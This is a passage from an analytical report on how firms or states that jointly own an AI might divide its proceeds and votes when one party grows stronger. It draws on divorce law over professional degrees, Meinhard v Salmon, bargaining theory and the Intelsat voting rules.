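In the running example, A's rise to 40 and B's drop to 2 would happen together, and the split would be 69/31. Okin thought this kind of power unjust. She proposed giving both spouses an equal legal claim to everything the household earns. She also proposed that after a divorce both households have the same standard of living, in most cases for at least as long as the couple's old division of labour had lasted. The first proposal would fix the shares directly, and the second would bring the fallbacks closer together.

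Okin relied partly on the sociologist Lenore Weitzman's estimate that women's standard of living fell by 73% in the year after divorce, while men's rose by 42%. Richard Peterson reanalysed the same data in 1996 and found that women's fell by 27% and men's rose by 10%. This gap is much smaller but still favours men, as Okin's argument requires.

Okin argued that a wife's role isn't simply her choice, because girls grow up expecting to be the main carer and women's lower wages make any other arrangement costly for a couple. Two firms that start as equals face no such pressure, so this part of her argument doesn't help B. The rest of her argument still could, as with Anderson's unpaid carer.

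### Three rulings on degrees

When one spouse works while the other studies and they divorce soon after graduation, the graduate's new earning power is often the only thing of value they have. American courts have treated it in three ways.

Anne and Dennis Graham had no savings when their six-year marriage ended in Colorado. Anne had worked full-time for an airline, provided 70% of the couple's financial support and done most of the housework, while Dennis earned an engineering degree and an MBA. The trial court valued the MBA's effect on his future earnings at $82,836 and awarded her $33,134 of it, to be paid at $100 a month, which would have taken more than 27 years.

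The Supreme Court of Colorado decided that she should get nothing. Lee (1978) reasoned for the majority in *In Re Marriage of Graham* that a degree isn't property, because its holder can't sell it, pledge it or leave it to anyone. A judge could still consider her support when dividing other assets or setting maintenance (regular payments to a former spouse). But the Grahams had no other assets, and she hadn't asked for maintenance.

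Three justices dissented. Justice Carrigan wrote that the asset was the husband's increased earning power, not the degree, and that courts already put a dollar value on lost earning power when someone is injured or killed. Carrigan added that Colorado law seemed to allow maintenance only for people who couldn't support themselves, which would rule out maintenance for a wife with a steady job.

New Jersey's Supreme Court took a middle course. June Lee Mahoney had contributed about $24,000 to the household during the 16 months her husband spent on an MBA. Pashman (1982), in *Mahoney v. Mahoney*, agreed that a degree isn't property, partly because its value depends on a career that may never happen. If a court misjudges that value, it can't reopen the division of property later. But Pashman thought it unfair for one spouse to accept support on the understanding that both would benefit and then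 keep the whole benefit.

The court therefore created *reimbursement alimony*, which repays money that one spouse put into the other's training with that shared expectation. It can cover household bills as well as fees, but not any of the increase in earnings.

New York's highest court went furthest in dividing strength gained during a marriage. Loretta O'Brien had earned 76% of the couple's income during a nine-year marriage, given up the chance to finish her own teaching qualification, and moved to Mexico while her husband studied medicine there. He filed for divorce two months after getting his medical licence. Her expert valued the licence at $472,000 by comparing what an average surgeon and an average college graduate would earn up to age 65. The trial court awarded her 40% of that, $188,800, in 11 annual instalments.

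Simons (1985), in *O'Brien v O'Brien*, held for the Court of Appeals that the licence was marital property, which a judge could divide. New York's statute treated marriage as an economic partnership and expressly mentioned contributions to a spouse's career. Simons compared the licence to a house to explain why repaying the wife's contribution was not enough. If one spouse made the down payment and the house rose in value, nobody would limit that spouse to getting the down payment back. The difference was large here, because the same expert valued the wife's contribution to her husband's education at only $103,390.

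Judge Meyer agreed with the result but wanted judges to be able to revise such awards. The husband was training as a surgeon but said he wanted to return to internal medicine, and an award based on a surgeon's income might force him to stay in surgery to pay it.

These rulings decide what each spouse takes when they separate. If partners stay together and renegotiate, such a rule would set their fallbacks. The table applies each approach to A's gain of 30, assuming that repaying B's past support for A's training would cost A 4 a year.

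| Rule if the firms part | A's fallback | B's fallback | Split if they stay (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps the whole gain (*Graham*) | 40 | 10 | 65/35 |
| A repays B's support (*Mahoney*) | 36 | 14 | 61/39 |
| A pays B 40% of the gain (the trial court's award in *O'Brien*) | 28 | 22 | 53/47 |

Even 40% of the gain would bring the firms most of the way back to their old terms. Repayment helps B much less, because it depends on what B spent rather than on what A gained.

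What A's engineers have learned resembles a degree in that nobody can sell it. But A could sell its servers, and perhaps its copy of the software, so the Colorado majority would have had less trouble calling those property. The fear of a wrong forecast also matters less while the firms stay together, because they can correct their estimate of A's fallback each year, though they would still be estimating what A could earn in a business it hasn't started.

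### New York's change of statute

No other state adopted New York's rule, according to Verdict's legal commentary *A Leader with Few Followers* (2015). Ten years after the *O'Brien* ruling, Titone (1995), writing for the same court in *McSparron v. McSparron*, acknowledged that judges had struggled with it, since they had to decide how much of each career to credit to the other spouse. New York Appellate Digest's *Nursing License Not Marital Property/Criteria Explained* reports that a spouse who wanted a share had to show a substantial contribution. Judges could award less if the degree owed more to its holder's own ability and hard work.

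The valuations were another problem. The New York City Bar Association's *City Bar Provides Recommendations to Law Revision Commission on Divorce Maintenance Laws* called the rule "difficult and costly to implement", because experts had to forecast a person's income and convert it to a present value.

In 2014 a group of state senators proposed dropping the rule. In their memo, published with New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7266A* (2014), they wrote that this would do a great injustice to spouses who had sacrificed their own careers unless maintenance was reformed to take the rule's place. They wanted a formula based on both spouses' incomes and the length of the marriage, so that nobody would have to value a degree. They also wanted payments that could continue after the recipient remarried, as payments for a share of property do.

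That bill didn't pass, but the legislature abolished the rule the following year through New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7645* (2015), which included a maintenance formula but still ended payments when the recipient remarried. The supporting spouse therefore lost the claim to a share of the earning power without getting one of the two protections the senators had thought essential. Judges must still consider that spouse's contributions to the other's career when they divide other property, but this is little help when the couple has almost no other property, as was true of the O'Briens.

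Under the formula, if there is no child support to pay, maintenance is the lower of two amounts. One is 30% of the payer's income minus 20% of the recipient's, and the other is 40% of their combined income, minus the recipient's income. If one spouse earns $150,000 and the other $50,000, these come to $35,000 and $30,000, so the guideline is $30,000 a year. For a nine-year marriage, the guidelines suggest payments for no more than about 32 months, while a surgeon's higher income can last for decades.

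New York's experience counts against any plan that needs experts to value A's new strength at every renegotiation, but much less against B's underlying claim. The senators who wanted to end the rule still thought the supporting spouse was owed something, and so did the New Jersey judges who had refused to divide a degree.

### How divorce rules affect couples who stay together

If Okin was right about exit and voice, a change in what spouses would get from a divorce should also affect couples who never divorce. Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, many American states began letting either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. States also divided property differently. Voena (2015), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, used these differences to estimate a model in which couples can renegotiate their shares once either spouse is free to leave.

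In states that divided property equally, couples saved more after the law changed, and fewer wives had jobs. In an earlier version, *Yours, Mine and Ours*, Voena estimated that savings rose by about 20% more in those states than in states with other rules. Microeconomic Insights' *Divorce laws and the economic behavior of married couples* notes that these effects appeared among couples who were already married, so they can't simply reflect different people choosing to marry under the new law.

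In the model, the results come from what wives could fall back on if they divorced. If a wife had been getting much less than half of what the household consumed, her husband had a reason to offer her better terms once she could leave without his consent and take half the property. Voena concludes that the change transferred resources to these wives, and that working less was part of what they gained. Okin might have seen this gain less favorably, because a wife who stops working could earn less if the marriage later ended.

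The evidence supports the claim that fallbacks shape the terms of a continuing partnership, and suggests that B could improve its share by securing a right to part of A's gain if the two split up. But Voena also found that the equal-division rule distorted how much couples saved. The American Economic Association points out that newlyweds now tend to have more equal earning power than the couples Voena studied, so the effect may be weaker today.

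### A partner who took the next lease

The same question can arise between business partners even when neither partner's earning power in the job market has changed. In 1902 Walter Salmon, who ran buildings in New York, took a 20-year lease on the Hotel Bristol at Fifth Avenue and 42nd Street. Morton Meinhard, a wool merchant, agreed to pay half the cost of converting and running the building and to bear half of any losses. In return he would get 40% of the profits for the first five years and 50% after that. Salmon alone managed the building, which lost money at first but later made both men a great deal.

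By 1922 the hotel's landlord, Elbridge Gerry, also owned the land next to it and wanted a tenant who would redevelop the whole site. He tried several other people and failed to reach a deal. With less than four months left on the old lease, he approached Salmon, who signed a new lease through a company he owned. The new lease could run for up to 80 years and required a new building costing $3 million. Meinhard learned of the lease only after it was signed, and he sued.

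In *Meinhard v Salmon* (1928), the New York Court of Appeals gave Meinhard half of the new lease by four votes to three. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that partners in a joint venture owe each other "the duty of the finest loyalty", a stricter standard than the honesty expected of people trading in a market. Gerry had come to Salmon because Salmon was in possession of the hotel, which he held on behalf of both men. The opportunity therefore belonged to the venture, and Salmon should at least have told Meinhard about it so that Meinhard could compete for the lease.

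Salmon could have made a good argument from desert. He had given the venture his time and labour and made it a success, while Meinhard had supplied only money and had already done very well. Cardozo conceded that Meinhard's demand might look grasping, but held that this was irrelevant between partners. It also did not matter that Gerry might have preferred Salmon anyway, because a court could not know what Meinhard would have offered given the chance.

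The referee who first heard the case tried to separate the old venture's part of the gain from the rest. He gave Meinhard only 25%, half of the value that came from the hotel's own site. The Court of Appeals refused to separate the gain, because one building would cover all the land and Salmon, who had agreed to combine the sites, had to bear any inconvenience that caused. Meinhard had to take on half of the obligations.

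These two approaches would give A and B different results. If 10 of A's gain came from its own investment, the referee would have the firms share only the other 20, for a split of 55/45. Cardozo would have them share all 30 if nobody could separate the two parts, which returns the split to 50/50. But B would have to pay half of what A had invested, and decide whether to join before knowing if the investment would succeed.

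The judges treated benefit and control differently. If Salmon chose to transfer shares in the company instead of an interest in the lease, he would keep half of them plus one, or 501 out of 1,000. The original agreement had put him in charge, and an equal division of the shares might have taken that control away. Salmon therefore kept the control he already had, but he gained no more from his new strength. A could cite the case to keep a casting vote that B had granted at the outset, but not to demand a new one.

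Judge William Andrews dissented. He thought the two men had agreed to exploit one lease for 20 years, and that Salmon had kept the bargain by paying out the profits until it ended. Gerry had refused to renew the old lease on any terms, and the new one covered more than twice as much land. Andrews saw no fraud and no good reason to extend a limited venture into one that might last 80 years. He compared the case to two people who rent a yard while they resurface a road. In his view, if one of them secretly arranged to rent the yard afterwards for an iron foundry, the other would have no complaint.

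Andrews would have the better argument if A and B's contract had a fixed end date and said that each firm would keep whatever it had on that date. His argument is weaker if A gained its new strength by using its role in the project to take something that both firms might have had. For example, A would be acting much as Salmon did if it ran the AI from day to day, noticed that one of the AI's designs would attract a large new customer, and quietly signed up that customer for itself.

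But even Cardozo left partners some room to gain separately. He assumed that Salmon could have kept a lease on a building far away, and he left open whether Salmon would have had to share the disputed lease if he had told Meinhard about it and then won it in open competition. The court also didn't make Salmon share the value of the experience he had gained in 20 years of managing the hotel. If A's 40 comes mostly from skills that its engineers learned openly on the job, B can draw little support from the case.

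### Changes that both parties accept

Courts also must decide when to enforce an agreed change to a contract. Under section 89 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that the American Law Institute published in 1981, a promise to change a contract that neither side has fully performed is binding if the change is "fair and equitable" in view of circumstances the parties didn't anticipate when they made the contract. Restatements aren't legislation, but American judges often follow them.

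Two cases show the distinction the rule is meant to draw. In the first, fishermen who had agreed to work a season in Alaska stopped work there until the company, which had no time to replace them, promised them more money. In 1902 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because the men had offered only the work they already owed. In 1974 Rhode Island's Supreme Court, drawing on a draft of the section, enforced the city of Newport's promise to pay a refuse collector another $10,000 a year after his rounds gained 400 new homes instead of the 20 to 25 a year he had expected.

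A could say that neither firm anticipated its rise from 10 to 40. But the refuse collector had much more work to do for the same pay, whereas A is asking for 15 more a year for the same contribution. A is closer to the fishermen, except that it has a right to leave and they didn't.

If A has the right to end the contract, section 89 may be unnecessary. By agreeing to stay, A gives B something A didn't already owe, so a court would probably enforce a 65/35 split that B had signed, without having to decide whether it was fair. If the contract still had years to run, A would need to justify the change. In either case, section 89 only helps to determine whether B is bound once it has agreed, and does not oblige B to agree.

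### Loyalty and a court that can enforce it

Meinhard won because he and Salmon already owed each other a legal duty of loyalty. Two firms that build an AI together may not owe each other that duty. Companies often state in their contracts that they are not partners. A judge may look past that label, but courts usually let sophisticated firms decide how much loyalty they owe each other. Delaware law allows members of a limited liability company to waive the duty, and if B accepted such a waiver, it could hardly rely on Cardozo's opinion.

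A couple who share a household robot are in a stronger position. If they are married, the law gives them claims on each other that they didn't have to negotiate, and a judge can consider what each will have to live on. Those claims are meant for people who depend on one another, so they apply to B only to the extent that it gave up its independence for the joint project. Even then, a firm failing is different from a person being unable to pay the rent.

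Okin's worry about who decides applies to shared AIs as well as marriages. A judge can order a payment when a marriage ends, but is unlikely to supervise who gets their way while it lasts. Courts would also be unlikely to supervise most daily choices about what a shared AI works on. If A gains a larger say and uses it gradually, B may have nothing as definite as a lease to bring to court.

Principals that are states have the least protection. They normally deal with each other at arm's length, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between them only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The court also has no police to enforce its judgment. A New York court forced Salmon to hand over half of his lease, but a state that had grown much stronger through a shared AI could refuse to comply, and its new strength might make it harder for others to pressure it.

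## Rules for keeping the gain out of the new bargain

Principals who can't rely on a court can still write a rule for future changes into their first contract. Comparing such rules takes a fuller example than the running one, in which the firms started with equal fallbacks and the AI's proceeds never grew. Suppose that when the firms signed, A could get 30 a year alone, B could get 10 alone, and the AI brought in 100. Nash's formula first gives A 60 and B 40. Some years later, the AI brings in 160, A could get 60 alone, and B could still get only 10. A's own later investment added 10 to its fallback, and the shared AI added the other 20.

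| Rule | Where A and B start | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current fallbacks | 60 and 10 | 105 | 55 |
| Frozen percentages | 60% and 40% | 96 | 64 |
| Corrected fallbacks | 40 and 10 | 95 | 65 |
| Original fallbacks | 30 and 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Existing deal plus half the growth | 60 and 40 | 90 | 70 |

Under frozen percentages, the firms keep their old shares of the total. Under the other rules, each firm gets its starting amount plus half of what remains. Current fallbacks follow the power-tracking view. Corrected fallbacks come closest to the neutralising view, because they leave out exactly the 20 that A gained from the AI. The other three rules also ignore A's stronger fallback, whatever its source.

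Both firms do better than under the first deal whichever rule they choose. They are arguing over 15 a year, the difference between 105 and 90, so an elaborate procedure for finding the right number could easily use up much of that amount.

### What the firms would have to know

| Rule | What the firms must know besides the AI's proceeds | A leaves once its fallback passes |
|---|---|---|
| Current fallbacks | What each could get alone now | 150 |
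| Frozen percentages | Nothing | 96 |
| Corrected fallbacks | What each could get alone now, and how much of that comes from the AI | 95 |
| Original fallbacks | What each could get alone at signing | 90 |
| Existing deal plus half the growth | What each received under the last deal | 90 |

If the split is based on current fallbacks, A stays as long as there is any surplus to divide, which is the rule's main advantage. But nobody can observe what A would earn alone while it is still in the partnership, so A can exaggerate. A gains 5 for every 10 it adds to its estimate, and B can exaggerate in the same way. A can also raise its real fallback at the project's expense by steering the AI towards work that strengthens A.

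Corrected fallbacks require the same estimate and then a harder one. Let i be the part of A's rise that the firms credit to A's own investment. Then

A's share = 90 + i/2

With i at 10, A gets 95, so A has a reason to describe what its engineers learned from the AI as the result of its own training budget. B has a reason to reply that the training would have been useless without the AI. New York's experience with valuing degrees suggests that experts would charge a lot to assess these claims and still disagree. The firms could narrow the dispute by agreeing at signing that A gets credit only for investments it declares when it makes them, at a fixed rate of return. The result would be less accurate, but B could check each claim at the time.

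The correction has to cover losses as well as gains. If B closed its research group for the sake of the project and could now get only 2 alone, a split based on current fallbacks would give A 109 and B 51. The correction would restore B's fallback to 10. The table's figure of 95 for A's departure also assumes that any further rise in A's fallback comes from the shared AI. If the rise comes from A's own investment, A's share rises half as fast as its fallback, and A stays until its fallback passes 130.

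If the firms bargain from their original fallbacks, they only need a record of what each could get alone when they signed. Each had a reason to exaggerate then, but they have to settle the numbers only once. However, the record goes out of date. If A's other business has since declined and A would now get only 15 without the AI, A still starts from 30. The rule also excludes more than the neutralising view requires, because A gets nothing for the 10 that came from its own investment, or for a rise unrelated to the partnership.

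Frozen percentages require the least information, but they are less neutral than they seem. In the first deal, A received 20 more than B, which was exactly the difference between their fallbacks. When the proceeds grow to 160, keeping the same percentages increases that lead to 32. A takes 36 of the 60 in growth and B takes 24, even though A's original advantage hasn't grown.

In a bad year the effect reverses. Suppose the proceeds fall to 45 while A's fallback is still 30 and B's is still 10. The firms can get 5 more together than apart, but a 60% share would give A 27, less than its fallback, so A would leave. If each firm instead got its original fallback plus half of the extra 5, A would get 32.5 and B 12.5, and both would stay.

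All five rules depend on honest accounts. If A handles the billing, it could record 10 of the AI's income as its own sales. With frozen percentages, A would gain 4, the part it should have paid to B. Under the other four rules, A would gain 5, even if its fallback stayed the same. B can hire an auditor to look for missing income, which is a much more ordinary job than estimating what A would have become without B.

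### When a fallback drops below the baseline

To correct A's fallback, the firms have to estimate a no-interaction baseline, and a party's fallback can be above or below its baseline. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) builds a model around the gap between fallback and baseline, in which humans and AI systems bargain with each other over resources. In this report's case, A and B are the AI's owners, and the AI itself doesn't bargain.

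In the model, humans with a fraction x of all resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their baseline payoff is about 0.63. If bargaining fails, they lose a fraction δ of this baseline, perhaps through fighting or because the AI outcompetes them for land and energy. Their fallback is (1 − δ) times the baseline.

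Suppose δ is one half and AI makes resources four times as productive. Humans then need a quarter of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, but they need less than a tenth to match their fallback. If they get 15%, they have a reason to accept the deal and nobody has to fight, but they are worse off than if AI had never existed.

The same thing could happen to B. Suppose A's fallback rises to 150 and B, having given up its own research, would get nothing on its own. Bargaining from current fallbacks then gives A 155 and B 5. B would accept, although it would have had 10 had it never met A.

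Mohseni uses the baseline to test the hope that humans and AI will keep benefiting from each other, and doesn't claim that the baseline is the right standard of fairness. B still needs a moral argument, such as Gauthier's, to argue that A and B should bargain from their baselines. Mohseni also points out that if the AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is whoever controls it. The model then more closely resembles a partnership in which A has taken control of the AI and can use it against B.

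### Splitting only the growth

The last rule in the table starts from what the firms already receive, which is 60 for A and 40 for B, and gives each half of the 60 by which the proceeds grew. A also starts from 60 under current fallbacks, because 60 happens to be both its old share and what it could now get alone. The two results differ only because B starts from 40 if the old deal stands and from 10 if it lapses.

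In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, the economist Ehud Kalai (1977) proposed an axiom that supports building on the old deal. It applies to a bargain in two steps. As O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) explain in *Bargaining with an agenda*, the parties first choose from a limited set of agreements, and their choice becomes their fallback when they bargain over the full set. The axiom requires them to reach the same final agreement whichever limited set they start with.

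The growth rule passes this test. If the proceeds rise from 100 to 130 and then to 160, the firms' shares move from 60/40 to 75/55 and then to 90/70, which is where a single rise from 100 to 160 would have put them. Neither firm can gain by calling for talks early or by dividing them into stages.

When the parties can't pay each other, Nash's solution can fail the same test. In the earlier case, the firms share 100 hours of the AI's time, both fallbacks are 0, and an hour is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. An upgrade then makes an hour worth 3 to each firm. The table shows how much each firm's share of the hours is worth to it after the upgrade.

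| How the firms negotiate | Nash's solution (A/B) | Equal gains (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the upgrade | 150/150 | 150/150 |
| Before the upgrade, and again after it | 125/175 | 150/150 |

In the first of two negotiations, Nash's solution gives each firm 50 hours, worth 50 to A and 100 to B. The upgraded AI is worth 300 in total, so in the second negotiation the firms divide the remaining 150 equally, and A ends with 125 and B with 175. B would therefore want to negotiate early, and A would want to wait. If the firms instead gain equally in each negotiation, each has about 67 after the first and 150 after the second.

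Kalai's axiom also ensures that expanding the options never leaves any party worse off. The first agreement becomes the fallback in the second step, and nobody accepts less than their fallback. The final result must be the same even if the parties skip the first step, so this protection also holds when they bargain over the expanded options all at once.

Kalai used the axiom to characterise the *proportional* solutions, in which the parties' gains are always in the same ratio. The axiom doesn't determine that ratio. If the firms had agreed that A would get two thirds of every gain, A would receive 40 of the growth and B 20, for a split of 100/60, and the axiom would still hold. Dividing the gains equally needs a further reason, such as the firms having equal standing in the project.

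*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker version of the axiom, combined with several standard conditions, permits two solutions. One gives the parties equal gains, and the other maximises their total utility without leaving anyone below their fallback. The second wouldn't help A and B divide money, since every split of 160 has the same total.

Equal gains also require the parties to compare their utilities. O'Neill and colleagues avoid this by studying options that expand continuously, so that each agreement immediately becomes the starting point for the next. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then give the same result, in which the ratio of the parties' gains at every moment equals the rate at which one could give up utility to benefit the other. If they are dividing money, each party again gets half of the growth.

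But this solution meets a weaker condition than Kalai's, and its result depends on the order in which the options appear. A principal that decides which of the AI's abilities to develop first could therefore influence its share without mentioning its fallback.

A can object that this argument assumes what B has to prove. Kalai treats the first agreement as the fallback for the second step, but A can end its contract with B, so the firms wouldn't get the old deal if talks failed. The axiom doesn't answer this objection, but the firms could address it in advance with a clause that keeps paying 60 to A and 40 to B during any talks and holds back the extra 60 until they agree. Under the alternating-offers model described earlier, they would then settle on 90 for A and 70 for B, since A's outside option of 60 is too small to affect the result. If the clause preserved the old percentages instead,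 the firms would receive 96 and 64 during talks, and neither would have a reason to settle for less.

Building on the old deal also preserves whatever was wrong with it. Using the original fallbacks gives the same split as the growth rule here only because the first split followed Nash's formula. If B had been short of cash at signing and accepted 80/20, the growth rule would give 110/50, while the original fallbacks would give 90/70. Someone who shares Rawls's objection to threat advantage would find even 90/70 too generous to A, because it includes the lead A brought to the partnership.

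Inflation can also be mistaken for growth. If all prices double and the AI's proceeds go from 100 to 200, the project has not grown in real terms, but splitting the extra 100 equally would give 110/90 instead of 120/80. Frozen percentages adjust automatically, but with an equal split of growth the firms would have to adjust the old deal for inflation, as they would the original fallbacks.

### If A could do better by leaving

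A's fallback of 60 is below its share under all five rules, so A has no reason to leave. But if the upgrade that raised the proceeds to 160 had also raised A's fallback to 100, entirely because of the shared AI, A would leave under every rule except the current-fallbacks rule, which would give it 125.

The smallest change that would make A stay is for B to pay it just over 100. B would then have nearly 60, compared with 35 under current fallbacks. The firms could write this payment into the contract as an exception to whichever neutralising rule they chose.

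The exception could matter before the upgrade happens. B was getting 40 under the first deal. If B expects the firms to use current fallbacks afterwards, it expects to lose 5 from an upgrade that adds 60 a year to the joint proceeds, so it has good reason to vote against the upgrade. If A can bind itself to accept 100, B stands to gain almost 20 and will vote in favour. So A may benefit from giving up some of its future bargaining power, since without B's vote it would stay at 60.

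B has to believe the promise, though. Mohseni describes a problem from the theory of conflict in which a party whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. The other party may then prefer to act while it still can. B might refuse the upgrade or end the partnership early, even though both firms would gain if the promise held. To make its promise believable, A could leave a deposit with a third party or let B keep control of something A will continue to need, such as part of the AI's software.

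### How Intelsat divided its votes

A rule for dividing growth doesn't cover control over the AI, which always adds up to 100% however productive the AI becomes. If the AI starts making a new kind of decision, the firms could share control of those decisions equally, but any other increase in A's control has to come out of B's.

Intelsat, which a group of states founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, faced this problem with a technology that one member dominated. According to William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes because it made the most use of international telephone services.

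At first, votes reflected use only as the founders had estimated it. Under the 1964 agreement, printed in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each member's votes equalled its quota, which also determined its share of the cost. The quota changed when members joined or left, or when some declined to put in extra money, but not when their traffic changed.

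New members reduced existing members' quotas, but together could take no more than 17% of the total. According to Forethought, this kept the American vote from falling below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a starting quota of 60.1% would have shrunk to 49.9%. A minimum of 50.5% would require a starting quota of about 61%.

Even with a majority, the United States couldn't settle the most important matters, such as approving a budget or choosing a type of satellite, without the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. For some decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement.

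The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, did tie members' positions to their actual use of the satellites (*Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). Each member's investment share matched its percentage of all use, subject to a minimum. Its votes on the board matched only the part of that share that came from international traffic and a few similar services, so domestic calls could increase a member's ownership without increasing its votes.

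The treaty also confirms that the United States could have no more than 40% of the board's votes, however much it used the system. But the limit applied to every member's representative, and only to votes. A member responsible for 55% of the traffic could still own 55% of the system, pay that share of its capital costs and receive the corresponding return. The other representatives divided the surplus votes equally. On a board of 21, a member entitled to 55% of the votes would give up 15 percentage points, and each of the others would gain 0.75. This would raise a representative with 1% of the votes to 1.75%, and one with 10% to only 10.75%.

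A member at the limit could still block most important decisions, because these needed two thirds of the votes and the remaining members had only 60%. But the board could also decide if all but three of its representatives agreed, however many votes they held, so 18 out of 21 representatives could overrule even the largest member. The organisation's two other assemblies gave every member one vote, although Forethought describes one of them as voting by use.

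If A and B divided their votes according to how much each used the shared AI, as Intelsat did with its satellites after 1973, A could get more say only by using the AI more. Pointing to what it could do alone wouldn't help. A would lose votes if it moved its work to a system of its own, whereas under Nash's formula a better system of its own would strengthen its position.

A could still inflate its use by giving the AI unnecessary tasks. Intelsat reduced that temptation by making members pay for the capacity they used and contribute capital in proportion. But basing votes on use doesn't fully exclude the gain. If the AI suits A's industry better than B's, A will naturally use it more, and the luck that raised its fallback will also raise its votes. Only the 40% limit would then restrict A's votes. With two principals, such a limit would have to be at least 50%, since their votes must add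 up to 100%.

The 1964 arrangements also normally required contracts for developing the satellites to let every member use the resulting inventions without paying royalties, but only for the shared system. A similar clause could stop A from using jointly financed research to strengthen its fallback, though A's engineers would still keep what they had learned.

The United States had agreed from the beginning to renegotiate. The 1964 text required a report on permanent terms by January 1969 and a conference within three months. The new terms had to protect existing investments and give all members some part in setting policy. The founders hoped to finish by 1970 but took three years longer. The old agreement stayed in force during the talks, so the United States had to give up votes only to new members.

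If bargaining theory were the whole explanation, that should have helped the United States keep its majority. According to Forethought, the United States promised new terms in exchange for a quick agreement that favoured it, and expected to do less well the second time. It also wanted other countries' goodwill during the Cold War, and needed them to build ground stations or let American companies build them. So Intelsat shows that a dominant member may give up votes, but the United States did so partly for reasons that a firm like A might not have.

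### Two proposals for a shared AGI

MacAskill has since drafted a treaty for a similar organisation to develop AGI, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He offers the plan tentatively and expects many of its details to be wrong. The United States would own 52% of the equity and the eight other founding countries 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that keep to the project's rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to later members and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no votes.

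This plan starts with frozen percentages, whereas Intelsat's permanent agreement adjusted a member's position to its use. If the AI made Japan far stronger, or the United States far weaker, their votes would stay the same until the members changed the treaty.

Changing the treaty would take two thirds of the votes, so the United States could always block a change. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to change the treaty. But if companies bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and could change the terms by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty does not include that requirement.

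The treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then AGI might have changed their fallbacks enormously, and a member it had strengthened could ask for more. The draft doesn't set a starting point for those talks or specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, so a member expecting to lose from new terms would have a reason to argue that it hadn't.

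The plan does more to limit what a member could get by leaving. The United States would host half of the computing power, but leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the AI's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, and give each founder a part. If this proves technically possible, decrypting the weights would require two thirds of the founders to agree. These measures would make it harder for the United States to take the AI for itself, and so would weaken its fallback. They would do less about skills, wealth or military advantages that members had already gained.

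*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes ordinary companies in which people and governments around the world can buy shares. A member that the AI has strengthened would have no claim to a larger share just because it could do better alone. It would have to buy shares from a willing seller or new ones from the company. B could refuse to sell its shares, but its percentage would fall if the company issued new ones to others.

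This rule treats A's strength as Nozick might, since A can use what it owns but can't demand better terms in return for staying. It doesn't keep the gain out entirely. If the AI made A rich, A could spend that money on more of the company. The effect on B might be much the same as if A and B had renegotiated, except that the sellers would have received a price they accepted.

Bostrom suggests that any one country might be limited to a high fraction of the shares, such as 20%. He also suggests several classes of shares, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, which could let a country get around the limit. If a company issued a million shares with one vote each and a thousand with 1,000 votes each, all with the same right to profits, a country that bought the thousand high-vote shares would get about 0.1% of the profits and half of the votes. A limit on A's say would have to apply to votes directly,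 as Intelsat's did.

The principal most likely to break the agreement may be the government of the country where the company is based. It could regulate the AI or stop its release without owning any shares, and Bostrom worries that it might seize the company once the AI became valuable enough. He therefore proposes pledges and treaties against confiscation, and data centres, spread across several countries, that would stop working if enough foreign governments withdrew their consent. He also expects that rich and powerful people who had invested in the company would defend it. But a government that the AI had made much stronger might need these investors' support less than it did when it gave the pledge.
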